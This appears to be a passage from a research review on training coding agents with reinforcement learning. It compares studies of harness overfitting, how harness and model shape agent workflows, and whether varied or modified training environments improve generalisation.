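The team behind KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model, reached a similar view of interface habits while training with reinforcement learning. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes three ways an agent can overfit to a fixed harness:

- It becomes tied to one format for actions and makes more parsing errors when the format changes.
- It depends on how the harness arranges the history of the conversation.
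- It relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans poorly without those prompts.

Of these, planning only when prompted comes closest to a limit on reasoning, because the agent may use fewer approaches in a simpler harness.

The developers therefore varied the call format, the handling of history and the amount of built-in planning during reinforcement learning. They used the simple mini-swe-agent and more complex harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. In other training data, they changed tool names and output formats but not what the tools did.

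KAT-Coder-V2.5's benchmark results don't show how much this variety helped. The developers tested the model through Claude Code, one of its training harnesses, so the scores don't measure transfer to an unfamiliar one. They also made many other changes, including repairs that cut the test environment's rate of faulty feedback from about 16% to below 2%.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,543 recorded rollouts from four harnesses, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified through the same four and a simpler fifth. Their main question was how to compare attempts from different harnesses.

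Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed through one harness, while four attempts through another all fail. If GRPO compares attempts only within each harness, the model learns nothing from either group. If GRPO pools all eight, the average reward is 0.5, so training reinforces the successes and discourages the failures. However, the first harness may have had better tools, in which case pooling rewards the agent for the harness it happened to use.

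Neither method helped much. Average success through the training harnesses rose by 0.48 percentage points over the supervised starting model with separate comparisons, and by 0.77 with pooling. Success through the new harness hardly changed. Success differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst training harnesses, much more than it changed with training.

The small gains don't show that training through several harnesses is ineffective. Le and colleagues' model solved only about 6% of tasks and learned from old rollouts, whereas the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment generated new ones as it improved. Le and colleagues also didn't compare their results with training through a single harness.

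| Study | Comparison in training | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One harness or three | Success through training and held-out harnesses |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Not isolated from other changes | Success through Claude Code |
| Le and colleagues | Separate or pooled rewards from four harnesses | Success and frequency of actions |

All three suggest that gains in one harness may not carry over to another. The KwaiKAT team warns that reinforcement learning through a fixed harness can cause overfitting, but Lee and colleagues found that it did no serious damage. Both could be right if the agent improves mainly in its training harness without getting worse in others, as happened with PARITY.

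### Whether the model or the harness shapes the workflow

Le and colleagues also compared how often agents searched, edited, tested and took other kinds of action, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Changing the harness gave divergences of 0.17 to 0.35 bits. Reinforcement learning with pooled rewards, tested in a fixed harness, gave at most 0.0029 bits. The small figure comes from comparing a model with a slightly retrained copy of itself, so different models could still work very differently in the same harness.

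Coding agents that share a harness and succeed about equally often can still work differently. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analyzed 143,209 rollouts from 117 models. They found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six workflow measures, such as how many actions the agents took and how often they ran tests. When the researchers split one agent's repeated runs into two halves, the halves differed this much only 6.4% of the time.

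The harness strongly affected how agents carried out these steps. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a generic shell-based harness, compared with 92% in Claude Code. Models also differed within the generic harness, where GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits by writing short Python scripts and Opus 4.7 made fewer than 5% that way.

An agent's workflow can also change when the model and harness stay the same. In Claude Code, raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest tested setting increased its average number of actions from 31 to 54. The share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. Badertdinov and Golubev didn't examine reasoning traces, so they can't tell whether the model used more strategies or applied the same one more thoroughly.

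*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzes 9,374 rollouts from 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and concludes that the model matters more than the harness. Pairs of agents with the same model but different harnesses both succeeded or both failed on 85% to 93% of tasks for the newer models, and on 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pairs with the same harness but different models did so on 47% to 88% of tasks.

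This comparison favors the model partly because the models' success rates varied widely, from 15% to 67% within one harness, SWE-agent. Two agents with those rates can agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, however similar their methods are. Agreement also measures only results, and two agents can fix the same bug in different ways.

The comparison of prompts is more informative about workflow. SWE-agent's instructions were about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' were about 5,600 and set out a detailed procedure. The same models chose different tools in the two harnesses but did similar amounts of checking, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. Changing the harness can therefore change which commands an agent uses without much affecting how it divides its effort.

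### Whether agents adapt to the task

Mehtiyev and Assunção also argue that coding agents use fixed strategies. They examined six agents on tasks grouped by the number of lines in the correct fix. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately whether the fix was short or long, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands read for about nine steps first. Each agent also spent a nearly constant share of its steps on checking.

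However, the length of a fix may not reflect what the task requires. The study found 12 tasks with fixes of at most ten lines that none of the 19 agents solved, usually because the agents repaired a symptom instead of its cause. Agents could therefore adapt to what a task requires without responding to the length of its fix. All 19 did adapt in one respect, by taking more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

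In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared an agent's behavior within and across tasks. They described each rollout by 12 features, such as length, errors and frequency of edits, and trained a classifier to predict success from them. For each rollout, they calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. They then compared these contributions between rollouts using cosine similarity, where 1 means the contributions follow the same pattern.

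| Agent | Similarity across all tasks | Similarity within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

A low score across tasks on this measure can reflect either useful adaptation or erratic behavior. Banerjee and Raichura interpret the Llama results as a lack of stable strategy across tasks, but an agent that adapts would also behave more similarly on repeated attempts at one task than on different tasks. A fixed routine would produce nearly equal scores like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

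The gap between Claude and Llama also depends on how similarity is measured. A direct comparison of the standardized features gave similarity across tasks of between 0.28 and 0.54 for every agent, with no clear advantage for Claude. The Llama agents shared a harness, so its effects can't be separated from those of the models. The 12 features describe the form of a rollout rather than its reasoning, and an agent could pursue two quite different ideas with the same number of edits and tests.

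### More environments, or better ones

Varying the harness gives an agent new ways to work on the same tasks, while varying the environment can also change which problems it faces and what it needs to work out.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) treats the number of environments as something developers can scale up, like the amount of data. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments (induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing). The model trained on synthetic problems had a higher pass@10 in programming and did better on mathematics tests outside its training domain.

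A higher pass@10 doesn't establish that the reasoning was more varied. The datasets also differed in more than the number of environments, because the four-environment data was synthetic and the other data was real. A cleaner test would compare one synthetic environment with four, using the same number of problems.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing existing environments can help more than adding new ones. Its software monitors an agent at work, identifies a weakness and modifies the environment to target it. In a household simulation, for example, it might hide a mug in a drawer, shorten the description of a room or remove a command that moves the agent straight to its destination.

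The last two changes narrow the agent's interface to make it practice something it would otherwise avoid. It has to explore and remember what it finds when it gets less information about the room, and it has to plan a route when the shortcut is removed. A restriction during training could therefore add a way of reasoning, at least if the agent previously relied on the shortcut.

On SWE-bench Verified, Huang and colleagues compared 300 environments modified to target the agent's weaknesses with equal numbers of original and newly generated ones. They used rollouts from each set to write short instructions, called skills, which they gave to the agent without changing its weights. Skills from the modified environments raised the agent's success rate from 47.7% to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for skills from the originals and 50.4% for those from the generated ones. Adapting existing environments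 therefore helped more than generating new ones, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of variety.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B in the household simulation. On familiar kinds of task, the model's success rate was 87.9% after training in modified environments and 81.4% after training in the originals. On unfamiliar kinds, the rates were 88.8% and 89.6%, respectively. This targeted practice clearly helped only on the familiar kinds, so it may not have taught more general ways of reasoning.

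When agents train in only one environment, the choice of environment also matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares how well agents keep their performance in other domains after reinforcement learning in one. It links better transfer to training environments that present more information and require more planning, but calls this evidence indicative because it covers few domains. Realism seems to matter less, since agents trained on Sokoban's abstract puzzles did well even in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.
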